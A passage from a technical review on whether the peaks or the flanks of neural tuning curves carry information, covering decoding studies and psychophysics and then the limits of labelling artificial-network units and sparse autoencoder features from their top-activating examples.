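With the same rule, the decoder thus relies on the peaks of tuning curves for coarse tasks and on their flanks for fine ones. Some weighting is necessary because judgements would be much worse if insensitive neurons counted as much as sensitive ones (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992).

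Jazayeri and Movshon acknowledge that real neurons share noise, but argue that a decoder should not correct for it, since correlations vary from stimulus to stimulus and the brain doesn't know the stimulus in advance. Later recordings weaken this argument. *Neuronal Correlations in MT and MST Impair Population Decoding of Opposite Directions* (2018) reported recordings from groups of neurons in MT and a neighbouring motion area, MST, under anaesthesia. Average correlations rose from 0.17 when all the dots moved together to 0.26 at 10 per cent coherence. Decoders that learned the correlations did better than decoders that ignored them, and training them only on fully coherent motion worked as well as training them separately for each coherence. The weights in this opposite-direction task depended mainly on how differently a neuron responded to leftward and rightward motion, not on its preferred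 direction.

Decoders trained to distinguish two similar orientations give the most weight to neurons whose flanks face the stimulus. Graf, Kohn and colleagues (2011), in *Decoding the activity of neuronal populations in macaque primary visual cortex*, and Berens, Ecker and colleagues (2012), in *A fast and simple population code for orientation in primate V1*, trained decoders on V1 recordings. The largest weights went to the neurons whose tuning curves best separated the two orientations. These results show which neurons carry the information, but not whether the monkey relies on them.

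### Nudging human judgements

Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination*, tested which signals people use by adding motion too weak to notice. Observers judged whether dots moved left or right or, in a fine task, whether they moved 10° to the left or right of straight up. On most trials, a few dots also moved in some other direction. Three people did each task, with about 5,000 trials each. The hidden motion biased their answers without changing their accuracy.

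In the coarse task, the bias was largest when the hidden motion was close to one of the alternatives, and smallest when it was at right angles to them. In the fine task, hidden motion 30° to 60° from the boundary biased choices most, more than equally strong motion towards one of the alternatives. Jazayeri and Movshon conclude that when the alternatives are close together, people give more weight to neurons tuned away from them.

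They discuss another explanation that also fits their data. An observer might compare the activity of only two groups of neurons, each tuned to one alternative. Hidden motion 40° from the boundary falls on the steep part of both tuning curves, so it excites one group more than the other. Motion towards one alternative is near the peak of both curves, so the difference between the groups is smaller. The table gives the predicted effect of hidden motion relative to equally strong motion towards an alternative, assuming that k = 2 and that the extra response follows the tuning curve.

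| Readout | Hidden motion 30° from the boundary | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons, with Jazayeri and Movshon's weights | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| All neurons, with optimal weights when every neuron has a high background rate | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Only the neurons tuned to the two alternatives | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

In two of the three observers, motion 90° from the boundary still had about as strong an effect as motion towards an alternative. This is closest to the last row, although the numbers depend on the assumed tuning width and there were only three observers. Jazayeri and Movshon reject the two-group explanation partly because it would waste information and partly because of recordings such as Purushothaman and Bradley's. The recordings are a good reason to reject it, but the hidden-motion experiment alone shows only that people are sensitive to motion well away from the boundary,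 not which neurons they rely on.

In a related experiment, Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) found that when people made a fine judgement about which side of a boundary dots were moving to, they also saw the direction as further from the boundary than it was. They did not misperceive the same stimulus in a coarse task. A decoder that gives the most weight to flanking neurons accounts for this illusion, because each spike from these neurons pulls the estimate away from the boundary.

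Staring at a grating weakens the response of the neurons that prefer its orientation. In *Postadaptation orientation discrimination* (1985), Regan and Beverley found that this made the grating harder for people to detect, but that their ability to tell small tilts apart suffered most at orientations about 10° to 20° away. Detection therefore seems to depend on neurons that prefer the orientation shown, and fine discrimination on neurons that prefer orientations further away.

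### Where people direct attention

Attending to a feature usually strengthens the responses of neurons tuned to it. When the target closely resembles the distractors, it should work better to strengthen neurons tuned slightly past the target, away from the distractors. Navalpakkam and Itti (2007), in *Search Goal Tunes Visual Features Optimally*, had people look for a line tilted 55° among lines tilted 50°. A neuron that prefers 55° responds almost equally to both, while a neuron that prefers a larger tilt responds more to the target because both tilts fall on its flank. On occasional test displays, people were drawn more to items tilted about 60° than to items with the target's tilt.

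In *Adaptive Allocation of Attentional Gain*, Scolari and Serences (2009) measured people's sensitivity to gratings at different orientations while they made a difficult discrimination. Attention improved sensitivity at orientations displaced from the target, as expected if attention strengthened the most informative neurons. People who showed this pattern more clearly by the end of testing also did better on the discrimination.

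Both experiments are evidence that people use the flanks, since the pattern affects or predicts their performance. Neither included neural recordings, so the role of neurons that prefer the displaced orientation is inferred. Navalpakkam and Itti's result also has a simpler explanation. People may search for whatever is "steeper than the rest", and an exaggerated target fits that description better than the real one.

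### Does training steepen the flank?

If fine judgements depend on slopes, practice might improve them by making slopes steeper. Schoups, Vogels and colleagues (2001) reported this in *Practising orientation identification improves orientation coding in V1 neurons*. They trained monkeys for months to identify small tilts around one orientation and then recorded from V1. Tuning curves had become steeper at the trained orientation, but only in neurons whose preferred orientation was about 12° to 20° away from it. Slopes did not steepen in neurons that preferred the trained orientation, or around an orientation that the monkeys had seen equally often without having to judge it.

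The result fits the theory closely, but it has not held up well in V1. Ghose, Yang and Maunsell (2002), in *Physiological correlates of perceptual learning in monkey V1 and V2*, also trained monkeys until their orientation judgements improved greatly, but found no such steepening. The main change was a somewhat weaker response among neurons tuned near the trained orientation. The two groups used different tasks, which might matter, though a general mechanism should work across tasks. The evidence is better in V4. Raiguel, Vogels and colleagues (2006), in *Learning to see the difference specifically alters the most informative V4 neurons*, found steeper slopes after training, again in neurons that preferred orientations some distance from the trained one.

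Steeper slopes add information, but they don't prove that the animal uses it. A monkey could also improve because later areas get better at decoding V1 responses that haven't changed. Recordings from very large populations make this possibility more plausible. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021, *High-precision coding in visual cortex*) recorded about 20,000 neurons at once in mouse V1 and could decode orientation differences of about 0.34°. Trained mice need differences nearly 100 times larger. The group attributes the gap to the areas that decode V1 activity, not to noise in V1. If mice leave this much information unused, finding information on a neuron's flank is weak evidence that the animal relies on it.

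### Flanks in the ears' timing code

Sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and animals use this time difference to locate low-pitched sounds. For a small mammal the difference never exceeds a few hundred microseconds. *A neural code for low-frequency sound localization in mammals* (McAlpine, Jiang and Palmer, 2001) reports recordings from neurons tuned to this difference in the guinea pig's midbrain. Each neuron's preferred difference was roughly an eighth of a cycle of the sound frequency to which it was tuned, so neurons tuned to lower frequencies preferred longer differences. At 250 hertz an eighth of a cycle is 500 microseconds, more than the animal's head can produce.

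The neurons' tuning curves were steepest near the midline, directly ahead, where a sound reaches both ears at the same time. A sound moving to the right raises the activity of neurons on one side of the brain and lowers it on the other, so the brain could locate the sound by comparing the two sides.

Harper and McAlpine's (2004) calculation explains why this arrangement suits small heads and low frequencies. The tuning curves are then so wide, compared with the range of natural differences, that a neuron with its peak inside the range would have its slopes outside it, where they would be no use. With a larger head or a higher frequency, the range spans a whole cycle or more, and neurons with evenly spread peaks do better. The barn owl, for example, locates prey with sounds of several thousand hertz, and at 5,000 hertz a cycle lasts only 200 microseconds. Its neurons have their peaks within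 the range of differences that it hears, and in its midbrain they form a map of the space around the head.

The guinea pig recordings show that the flanks carry information, but not that the animals use it, because no animal was locating sounds during the recordings. The owl's map doesn't prove that owls rely on peaks either, since every neuron in the map has flanks. An owl could find a mouse's rough direction from the most active place in the map and judge small shifts from the neurons around that place.

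### Bats that aim to one side

An animal that produces its own signal can choose where on the slope to place a target. Egyptian fruit bats find their way in the dark by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. Each click forms a beam of sound that is loudest in the middle and weaker to the sides. In *Optimal Localization by Pointing Off Axis*, Yovel, Falk and colleagues (2010) trained bats to land on a target in complete darkness while microphones around the room recorded the direction of each click.

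The bats clicked in pairs, aiming alternately to the left and right of the target, so that the steepest part of the beam fell on it each time. There, a small change in the target's direction produces the largest change in the strength of the echo. However, the echo is weaker than a centred beam would return, which makes the target harder to detect.

This experiment measured trained animals performing a natural skill, so it shows more directly than any of the recordings that animals use a slope, though the slope is that of the bat's sonar beam and not of a neuron's tuning curve. It shows that an animal can exploit a steep flank when it controls where the flank goes, but it doesn't identify which of the bat's neurons detect the difference in the echoes.

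## Do the strongest examples mislead about units in artificial networks?

A large artificial network contains far more units than anyone could study one by one, so researchers usually label them automatically. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard procedure for language models. A program runs the model over a large body of text and records how strongly a unit responds to each token (a word or part of one). It then collects the passages with the highest activations, known as the unit's top-activating examples. A second language model reads these and writes a short description of what they share. For image networks the examples are pictures, and researchers sometimes add one synthesised by gradient ascent.

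The units may be the network's own neurons, but in language models they are now often features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild one layer's activity from a large set of learned patterns, using only a few at a time. Each pattern is a feature, and its activation is how much of that pattern the rebuilt activity contains.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Randomly chosen features were easier to describe than randomly chosen neurons, which is the main reason for using them. Each feature's activation is

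f(x) = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is the layer's activity, w is the feature's list of weights and b is a constant. The cut-off at zero works like the rectifier in ResNet50.

### One neuron, several meanings

Doubts about top-activating examples go back at least to 2021, when Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took a single neuron in BERT, a language model, and collected the sentences that activated it most in each of several datasets. The sentences from any one dataset seemed to share a clear meaning, but that meaning differed between datasets. They attributed this partly to the datasets, since each covers only a narrow part of the language.

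Suppose a neuron's activation rises equally with how much a sentence is about sport and how old-fashioned its wording is. In a collection of news reports, where the wording hardly varies, the sentences that activate it most will all be about sport, while in a collection of nineteenth-century novels they will be the most archaic ones. Someone who saw only one collection would confidently give the neuron a label that described half of its behaviour. Similarly, the best face for a ramp-tuned face cell depends on the range of faces tested.

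Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, give an example in which one neuron's label held up in new data and another's did not. They compared two neurons that activated on JavaScript, a programming language, in a general collection of text. One was a "Rosetta neuron", meaning that a neuron in a separately trained model responded to the same tokens, and the other had no such match. They then used each neuron to pick JavaScript out of a new collection of code in several languages, by taking the functions that activated it most. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the Rosetta neuron scored 0.98 and the other scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from choosing at random. The second neuron seemed to respond to web programming more broadly.

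This was a single demonstration with a neuron chosen for its selectivity, so it doesn't show how often labels carry over. But it suggests that a label is more trustworthy if it still describes the unit's strongest responses in text that wasn't used to write it.

### Specificity falls with activation

Even within one dataset, the top examples may not represent the rest of a unit's activations. Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* tested this in a small model, using features that stood for an unambiguous set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The researchers calculated how much likelier those tokens were than all others at each level of activation. The features were less specific to those tokens at weaker activations.

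Templeton and colleagues tested more abstract features, for which nobody can list the right tokens. They drew about 1,000 activations per feature and asked Claude 3 Opus, another language model, to rate how well each passage fitted the feature's label. The scale ran from 0, for a passage unrelated to the label, to 3, for a token that the label described exactly. Strong activations nearly always fitted, and weaker ones fitted less well. The strongest activations of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure activated weakly on repair instructions about which through-holes to use.

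Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for why a feature's weak activations fit its label less well. The model may use the strength of an activation to represent how confident it is that a concept is present, or how central an example is. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or activity belonging to other features may leak in. The label may also be slightly wrong, with the error showing mainly at low activations. If strength represents how typical an example is, the label is right and the weak activations are borderline cases, but if the label is wrong, they are the best evidence against it.

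They were not very worried by the loss of specificity. They expected very weak activations to mean little, and noted that setting them to zero makes features more specific and hardly affects how well the autoencoder reconstructs the layer's activations. They also argued that the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour.

That argument depends partly on how one counts. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 10 on 50 of them and 1 on the other 950. The strong activations add up to 500 and the weak ones to 950, so the weak ones supply about two-thirds of the total. But the autoencoder's training penalises squared errors, and the strong activations supply 84 per cent of the summed squares. Each strong activation also matters ten times as much on its token as a weak one does. The 20 strongest examples would all come from the group of 50, so a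 reader would learn nothing from them about the other 950 tokens.

Templeton and colleagues chose their four test features because their meanings were clear. They said these features were not representative, so a typical feature could match its concept even less reliably at weak activations. They also found it hard to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present.

### Maxima and labels that don't describe the feature

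A feature's strongest activation sometimes has nothing to do with its label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, used autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer to examine features from Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's language model. A language model had written each feature's label from samples of text that activated it. The table gives some of the mismatches they found between label and activation.

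| Label, shortened | What activates the feature |
|---|---|
| The word "this" | Listed maximum of 245, only on the marker that opens every input |
| Weight loss and body shaping | Listed maximum of 100.5, only on the opening marker |
| Skincare and well-being | Listed maximum of 131, only on the opening marker |
| Climate change | Active on 96.7% of tokens |
| Accountability in institutions | Active on 93.9% of tokens |
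| References to coffee | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| Morocco | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |

The first three rows come from a list of eight features whose listed maximum occurs only on the opening marker, a special token that the software places before every text. The marker is therefore literally the optimal stimulus for these features, but it does not distinguish one text from another. The labels describe ordinary text, and they may do so correctly.

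The artefact matters most when someone judges other activations against the maximum. If text about dieting activated the weight-loss feature at a strength of 5, the response would look weak and doubtful because it is only 5 per cent of the listed maximum. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, call an activation weak if it is below a quarter of the maximum listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features and their labels. For features like these eight, the maximum over ordinary text is a more useful comparison.

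Ronge and colleagues also list six features that are active on more than 90 per cent of tokens, including one labelled "climate change". Even if one token in every hundred came from a passage about climate change, those tokens would make up at most about 1 per cent of the tokens that activate the feature. The label might still describe the strongest activations, as a preferred orientation can describe a neuron that fires at a high rate to every stimulus. But nobody could guess from the label that the feature is almost always active.

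The coffee feature shows a different kind of failure. "Coffee" appears in many more passages than "coffin", so a few strong examples could all be about the drink and not reveal the rule the feature follows. Another feature, labelled as references to drinks such as wine and coffee, did not respond to "coffee" alone. It mostly responded after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison".

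A third problem is that labels imply distinctions the features don't make. One layer had five features with different coffee-related labels. For each label, Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases that should have suited it best, and measured how all five features responded. The intended feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. As Ronge and colleagues acknowledge, these are examples and not a survey. They show that such failures exist in a widely used set of features, but not how common the failures are.

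### Synthesised text that beats the corpus

The best example in a collection of text may also be far from the best possible one. Optimising text is harder than optimising an image, because gradient ascent changes each pixel slightly and a word can't be changed slightly. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to do it. Their model receives a direction in another model's activity, such as the weights w of a feature, and writes a passage intended to produce activity in that direction. During training, they rewarded it according to how closely the activity evoked by its text matched that direction. Two older methods, which search for the best text token by token, took 82 and 280 times as much computing time as generating 64 passages this way.

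One study tested 512 features of Qwen3.6-27B, comparing each feature's strongest activation on eight generated passages with its strongest activation in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The generated text activated 89 per cent of the features. For 78 per cent, it reached at least half the strength of the strongest corpus example. For 31 per cent, it exceeded that example, which was therefore not the feature's maximum.

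After 64 attempts, the search had still not activated 6.5 per cent of the features. It failed most often on rare features and those that depend on position in a text. For example, it failed on 29 per cent of features relating to lists and tables but on only 0.1 per cent of those relating to topics.

He and colleagues tested feature labels by asking a language model to write passages that fitted each label, then measuring whether the passages activated the feature. The standard Neuronpedia label for one feature of the model Gemma-2-9B was coding syntax related to web development. Text written from that label produced an activation of 0. Text written from a more precise label, which named the programming language Dart and some of its components, reached 135.54, above the listed maximum of 80.589. GPT-5 labelled another feature as verbs ending in "-s", but the feature responded to the word "Hates"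 in film titles. Text containing such titles reached 12.44, more than four times the listed maximum.

Average results, as well as these two cases, suggest that many labels are poor. He and colleagues tested two layers in each of three models. Text written from Neuronpedia's default labels activated the intended feature 16 to 38 per cent of the time. Labels on the same site from more capable language models did better in almost every case. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the success rate rose from 21 per cent with the default labels to about 40 per cent with labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Poor labels are therefore partly due to the model that writes them, not just the examples it reads.

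The labels from He and colleagues' own method did best on this measure in all six layers, with success rates of 27 to 58 per cent. The method rewards a label for the single strongest activation its text produces, so it could favour a precise description of the peak over one that covers the feature's weaker responses.

### Testing a label away from the top

The most direct remedy is to show the label writer examples from the whole range of activations. For example, one can sort a feature's active tokens by strength, divide them into ten equal groups and take two examples from each. The weaker examples may confuse the label writer if they mostly reflect interference from other features. But they can also correct a label that is too narrow, and if no common description fits the examples, that is useful information about the feature.

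De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects labels. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 either passages from the corpus or the 16 strongest of 64 synthesised passages for each feature, and asked it to write a label. A judge then used the label to predict which unseen passages would activate the feature. With labels from corpus passages, the judge recognised 71 per cent of the passages that activated the feature. With labels from synthesised passages, it recognised only 38 per cent but was better at rejecting passages that did not activate the feature, so these labels were accurate but too narrow.

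They attribute this to their generator's tendency to write similar passages for the same feature. Choosing synthesised passages for variety instead of strength did not close the gap. This comparison changed where the examples came from, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling weaker activations. Still, it shows how a label can go wrong when it depends on a few nearly optimal inputs.

The second remedy is to test the label on text that should not activate the unit. Labs now commonly use two such tests. In detection, a judge reads the label and decides which of a mixed set of passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

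A wrong label can score well if the negative examples are random passages. Suppose a feature responds to the letters "coff", and of every 100 passages that activate it, 95 mention coffee and five mention a coffin. A judge given the label "references to coffee" would recognise 95 per cent of the activating passages and correctly reject almost every random one, so the label would score about 97 per cent. Passages chosen to resemble the label's subject are a harder test. If the label is right, text about espresso that doesn't contain the word "coffee" should activate the feature, and text about coffins should not.

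Common scores can also leave out the middle of the range. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted automatic scoring to features of image networks. They took the ten images that activated a feature most and gave a language model descriptions of the small patches in five of them, with each patch's activation. A language model then used the resulting label to predict patch activations in the other five images and in five random ones. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A label must therefore identify the right patches to score well, but it is never tested on how well it describes images that activate the feature moderately.

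Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score in a study with human participants, then compared it with standard measures that need no labels, such as how sparse the features are. These measures did not correlate with the score or with one another, so measuring a feature's sparseness cannot replace testing what its label predicts.

The third remedy is to look at the activation histogram, which shows how many tokens activate the unit at each strength. It needs no label and quickly exposes some of the problems in the table. A feature that is active on nearly every token has almost no tokens at zero. A feature whose maximum comes only from the opening marker has a separate cluster of values far above the rest. A histogram can't show what the tokens have in common, so it would not expose the coffin problem.

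Researchers still judge units by their strongest examples. Dravid and colleagues tested whether neurons in image networks become easier to interpret as the networks grow. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where in each image the neuron responded, and asked whether the responses reflected one coherent visual feature. As the networks grew, a larger share of Rosetta neurons passed and a smaller share of other neurons did. They describe this measure as a proxy suitable for comparing populations, which is reasonable if the bias from using only the top images is similar at every network size. It can't show that a particular neuron has a single meaning, because a second meaning could appear among images ranked below the top 20.

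Labels from top examples also influence methods intended to replace them. Meng and colleagues train a model to describe a feature directly from its weights. They found that Neuronpedia's labels vary substantially in reliability, so they kept only those that a judge rated coherent, specific and consistent with the examples, and used them as training data and as the standard for testing. They acknowledge that agreement with these labels doesn't prove a description correct. A method trained this way can inherit any error that the top examples share.

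### Where the parallel with neurons breaks

The argument that the flanks of a neuron's tuning curve carry more information than its peak assumes that the neuron's responses are noisy, but after training, most artificial units always produce the same activation for the same input. As noise shrinks to zero, Fisher information grows without limit wherever the tuning curve has any slope. Without noise, every part of the flank distinguishes neighbouring inputs perfectly, apart from the computer's rounding, so the steepest part has no advantage over the rest.

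Something similar to noise returns when one tries to infer a single property from a single unit. A neuron in an artificial network often responds to a mixture of features, and the other features vary from one input to the next. Dravid and colleagues treat this interference as noise in a mathematical model of how networks allocate their neurons. They describe how well a neuron represents a feature by its signal-to-interference ratio, R, which is the variance in its activation due to that feature divided by the variance due to everything else. If both are Gaussian, the neuron's activation carries

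½ log₂(1 + R)

bits about the feature, which is 1 bit when R is 3 and 2 bits when R is 15. The flank argument could apply here, since the interference makes neighbouring values of the feature hard to tell apart. But repeating the input won't average interference away, as it would with a neuron's noise. Reading other units might remove it, because they respond to the interfering features too.

Rarity is another reason to take weak activations seriously. As with Rolls and colleagues' face neurons, the rarer outcome conveys more information. A feature that is active on one token in 1,000 conveys about 10 bits whenever it is active, whereas the "climate change" feature conveys only 0.05 bits when active and 4.9 when inactive. In each case, the strongest activation may carry still more information, but even the weakest shows that the feature is on.

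Suppression has no direct counterpart in a feature cut off at zero. Text can push the sum w·x + b far below zero, but the feature's output is zero for all such text, so differences below the cut-off have no effect on the activity the autoencoder rebuilds. The strongest examples therefore leave out less about these features than about V4 neurons with two-tailed responses. This agrees with the difference Gondur and colleagues' volunteers showed between ResNet50 units and model V4 neurons.

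But some artificial units have no such cut-off, and the way researchers score units can hide the difference. Chiaburu and colleagues' scoring method, like the earlier one it is based on, sets negative activations to zero before comparing them with predictions. For a unit that can go negative, a label could therefore get a perfect score without accounting for anything that lowers the unit's activation.

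## What is the optimal stimulus good for, and what should be reported with it?

An optimal stimulus leaves out a great deal, but it can be tested experimentally. The image that a digital twin predicts will excite a neuron most should drive the living neuron more strongly than any other image. Two groups tested this in 2019, and their results are the best reason to take synthesised optimal stimuli seriously.

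### Showing the image back to the neuron

Walker and Sinz (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used calcium imaging to record more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once and another 100 ten times each. Overnight, the group trained a model to predict the responses and used it to synthesise most exciting inputs (MEIs) for 150 neurons per mouse. Over the next days, they found the same neurons by matching their positions in a three-dimensional scan and showed the mice the MEIs at a common brightness and contrast.

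The MEIs often contained sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes rather than the stripes of a Gabor patch. Walker and Sinz compared them with four other stimuli. The first was each neuron's linear filter, the pattern that best predicts its response as a weighted sum of pixels. The others were the Gabor patch that the twin ranked highest, the best patch from 5,000 new photographs, and the whole photograph that patch came from.

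| Rival image | Neurons that responded more to the MEI | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter (five mice) | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch (one mouse) | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph patch (one mouse) | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Whole photograph (one mouse) | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The second row is a problem for the energy model, because the optimal stimulus of an energy-model cell is a Gabor patch. But Walker and Sinz chose reliable neurons for which the twin most outperformed a linear model, so the table probably overstates how often a Gabor patch is the wrong label for a mouse V1 neuron.

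The advantage of synthesised images over photographs may also depend on how many photographs researchers search. Gondur and colleagues searched 500,000 photographs and found little difference in V4 between the best of them and synthesised images. The two studies used different species and brain areas, so the size of the collection is only one possible explanation.

Driving a neuron with a synthesised image is a demanding test that a twin with good average accuracy could easily fail, because the search favours images whose responses the twin overestimates. Suppose 5,000 images all evoke 20 spikes from a neuron, and the twin's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 spikes. The top-ranked image will have a predicted response of about 38 spikes and an actual response of 20. Gradient ascent makes the problem worse because it can reach images unlike any photograph in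 the training set, where the twin may be badly wrong.

Passing the test shows that the twin predicts responses accurately near the top of the neuron's range, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy over the rest. Even slightly below the top, Ding and colleagues' twins overestimated living neurons' responses.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a stricter test in macaque V4. They used a network model of the ventral stream to synthesise images intended to raise a recording site's firing above the highest rate that natural images had evoked. They succeeded at 68 per cent of sites, against 1 per cent expected by chance.

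They also tried to control whole populations, for example by raising the activity of one site while holding down the others. The control was imperfect but better than any achieved before. The image that drives one neuron best will often drive its neighbours too, so besides finding that image, the model must predict which changes to it will quiet the neighbours without quieting the target.

### Testing a model of the human brain

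The same search can check whether a model has learned what neuroscientists already know. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied it to a network that predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. They synthesised still images for seven visual regions, starting from five different random noise patterns for each region. They didn't use an image generator trained on photographs, so a face in an image could not have come from a generator's bias toward faces.

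Maximising a region's predicted response alone tended to produce images that drove many regions at once, so Bladon and Bent maximised the region's response minus the average response of the rest of the cortex. The resulting images are those that best set the region apart, so they are not quite its optimal stimuli.

The images for V1 were dense fields of small edges, and the patterns grew larger and more organised towards V4. The images for MT, the motion area, contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although the images were static. The images for the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other things, contained eyes, noses and jaws.

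The method worked less well for some areas. The parahippocampal place area responds to scenes and buildings, but the images optimized for it showed only parallel lines. The image for V3 had a higher predicted response in V4 (0.25) than in V3 (0.18), and the image for V2 drove V1 slightly more than V2.

Bladon and Bent compared their best synthesised image for the face area with only one photograph of a face. The predicted responses were 0.34 for the image and 0.08 for the photograph. The image with the highest response was not always the most face-like, and when displaying their results they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face the method had produced. They never showed the images to people, so the results are evidence that the model has learned the broad preferences of several regions, which is useful to know before relying on it, but they add no new evidence about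 the regions themselves.

### When one image is a fair summary

The optimal stimulus can be a good summary of a sparse neuron with a single peak, because the first thing to know about such a neuron is what makes it fire. In the mouse that Walker and Sinz tested most fully, the twin predicted that, on average, only 1.6 per cent of 5,000 photographs would drive a neuron to more than half its response to the MEI, and only 0.04 per cent, or two photographs, to more than three-quarters. If the response also falls smoothly around the peak, as in Wang and Ponce's 2022 maps, the optimal stimulus and a tuning breadth together describe the neuron's tuning almost completely.

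Most macaque neurons in V1 and V4 aren't sparse by Karantzas and colleagues' criterion, though, and even a sparse neuron may have a ridge instead of a single peak.

The other defence of the optimal stimulus is that finding it can take little recording time per neuron. The first day's recording in Walker and Sinz's experiment took about an hour and a half of viewing and supplied training data for thousands of neurons at once. Hubel and Wiesel spent at least two hours on each cell, though they were measuring more than the optimum. At that pace, 2,000 neurons would take at least 4,000 hours. A quick label for every cell also lets researchers see how preferences are arranged across the cortex and decide which cells to study more closely.

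Neurons' optimal stimuli can also predict the effects of intervening on those neurons. When Newsome and colleagues stimulated neurons in area MT, significant shifts in the monkeys' choices were almost always towards the neurons' preferred direction of motion. Few fuller descriptions of tuning have passed such a clear causal test.

Most of the other measurements also start from the optimum, including tuning breadth and the search for equally effective images. Even researchers studying the flanks of the tuning curve have to locate its peak first.

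### What to report with it, and what it costs

A fuller description would add five things to the optimum.

| Addition | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth along named dimensions | How fast the response falls, and where the flanks lie | Computing time on a twin. In the animal, Wang and Ponce's 20 axes took about 800 to 1,300 showings per site |
| A set of equivalent stimuli | Which changes the neuron ignores | A twin and, to confirm the images, a further recording session |
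| Least exciting input | What suppresses the neuron | A measured baseline, a twin that is accurate for weak responses, and a further session |
| Response distribution | Whether most stimuli leave the neuron near baseline | Thousands of different images, or a twin's predictions for them |
| Noise | How reliably a difference in mean response shows up | Repeated showings, which take time away from new images |

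A good twin greatly reduces the work of measuring the first four items in the table, because one set of recordings can supply all of them. Ranking a large collection of photographs with the twin gives the response distribution and candidates for both extremes in one pass. Many V4 neurons have no usable twin, though, and for those every item would need direct measurement.

Even with a digital twin, the experimenter must choose the dimensions along which to measure tuning breadth. "Half-width 12° in orientation" is clear, but there is no equivalent description for a V4 neuron that prefers a glossy curve on a rough background. Wang and Ponce avoided the choice by using directions in an image generator's code, so their axes have no simple names. Reporting breadth along two or three named dimensions is more useful to a reader, provided the experimenter also lists the properties held fixed.

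Finding equivalent stimuli takes a deliberate search, because repeated searches for the MEI can miss an invariance, as Cadena and colleagues' simulated complex cell showed. Walker and Sinz's repeated searches ended at much the same MEI, which they took as a sign that their selected cells had few obvious invariances. Ding and colleagues later found many neurons in mouse V1 with clear invariances.

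Noise is the only item that a standard twin can't supply, because researchers train it to predict the mean response. Walker and Sinz used 1,000 of their 6,000 showings for repeats. With ten repeats of one image, the estimated variance is typically off by nearly half its value. Reducing the error to 10 per cent takes about 200 repeats. Pooling many images helps if the variance depends on the mean in the same way for all of them. Measuring noise correlations requires recording the neurons at the same time.

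What matters most to report with the optimal stimulus depends on the claim. A claim about how precisely a neuron encodes orientation should come with the tuning breadth and the noise, because Fisher information depends on both. For a neuron with a high baseline, the least exciting input is probably the most useful addition, because Gondur and colleagues' volunteers gained almost nothing from seeing preferred images alone. A claim that a neuron "detects" something should come with the response distribution and the set of equivalent stimuli.

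### Describing both extremes in words

A description also has to be short enough for people to use. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tried to write such descriptions automatically for 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons from macaques. They used digital twins to rank 1.2 million photographs for each neuron, then took the 15 that excited it most and the 15 that excited it least. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, captioned each photograph in detail, then used the captions to summarise what the exciting images had in common and what the suppressing images had in common. For sparse neurons (95 in V1 and 39 in V4), they used only the exciting images.

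The summaries for V1 mostly mentioned edges, stripe width and contrast, which physiologists have known about for decades. Nobody had told the model to look for these, so finding them is a useful check on the method. The V4 summaries described combinations of shape, colour and texture. One neuron, for example, preferred an eye-like form with a bright highlight.

To test the summaries, Lad and colleagues turned each one into several prompts for an image generator. The summaries were poor at specifying where a feature should appear, so the researchers shifted, rotated and resized each image to find the version with the most extreme predicted response. A summary passed if its best image had a predicted response beyond a chosen percentile of the responses to photographs. As a control, they ran the same search on random photographs.

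| Area and type of summary | Neurons that passed the 5% threshold | Random photographs | Neurons that passed the 1% threshold | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

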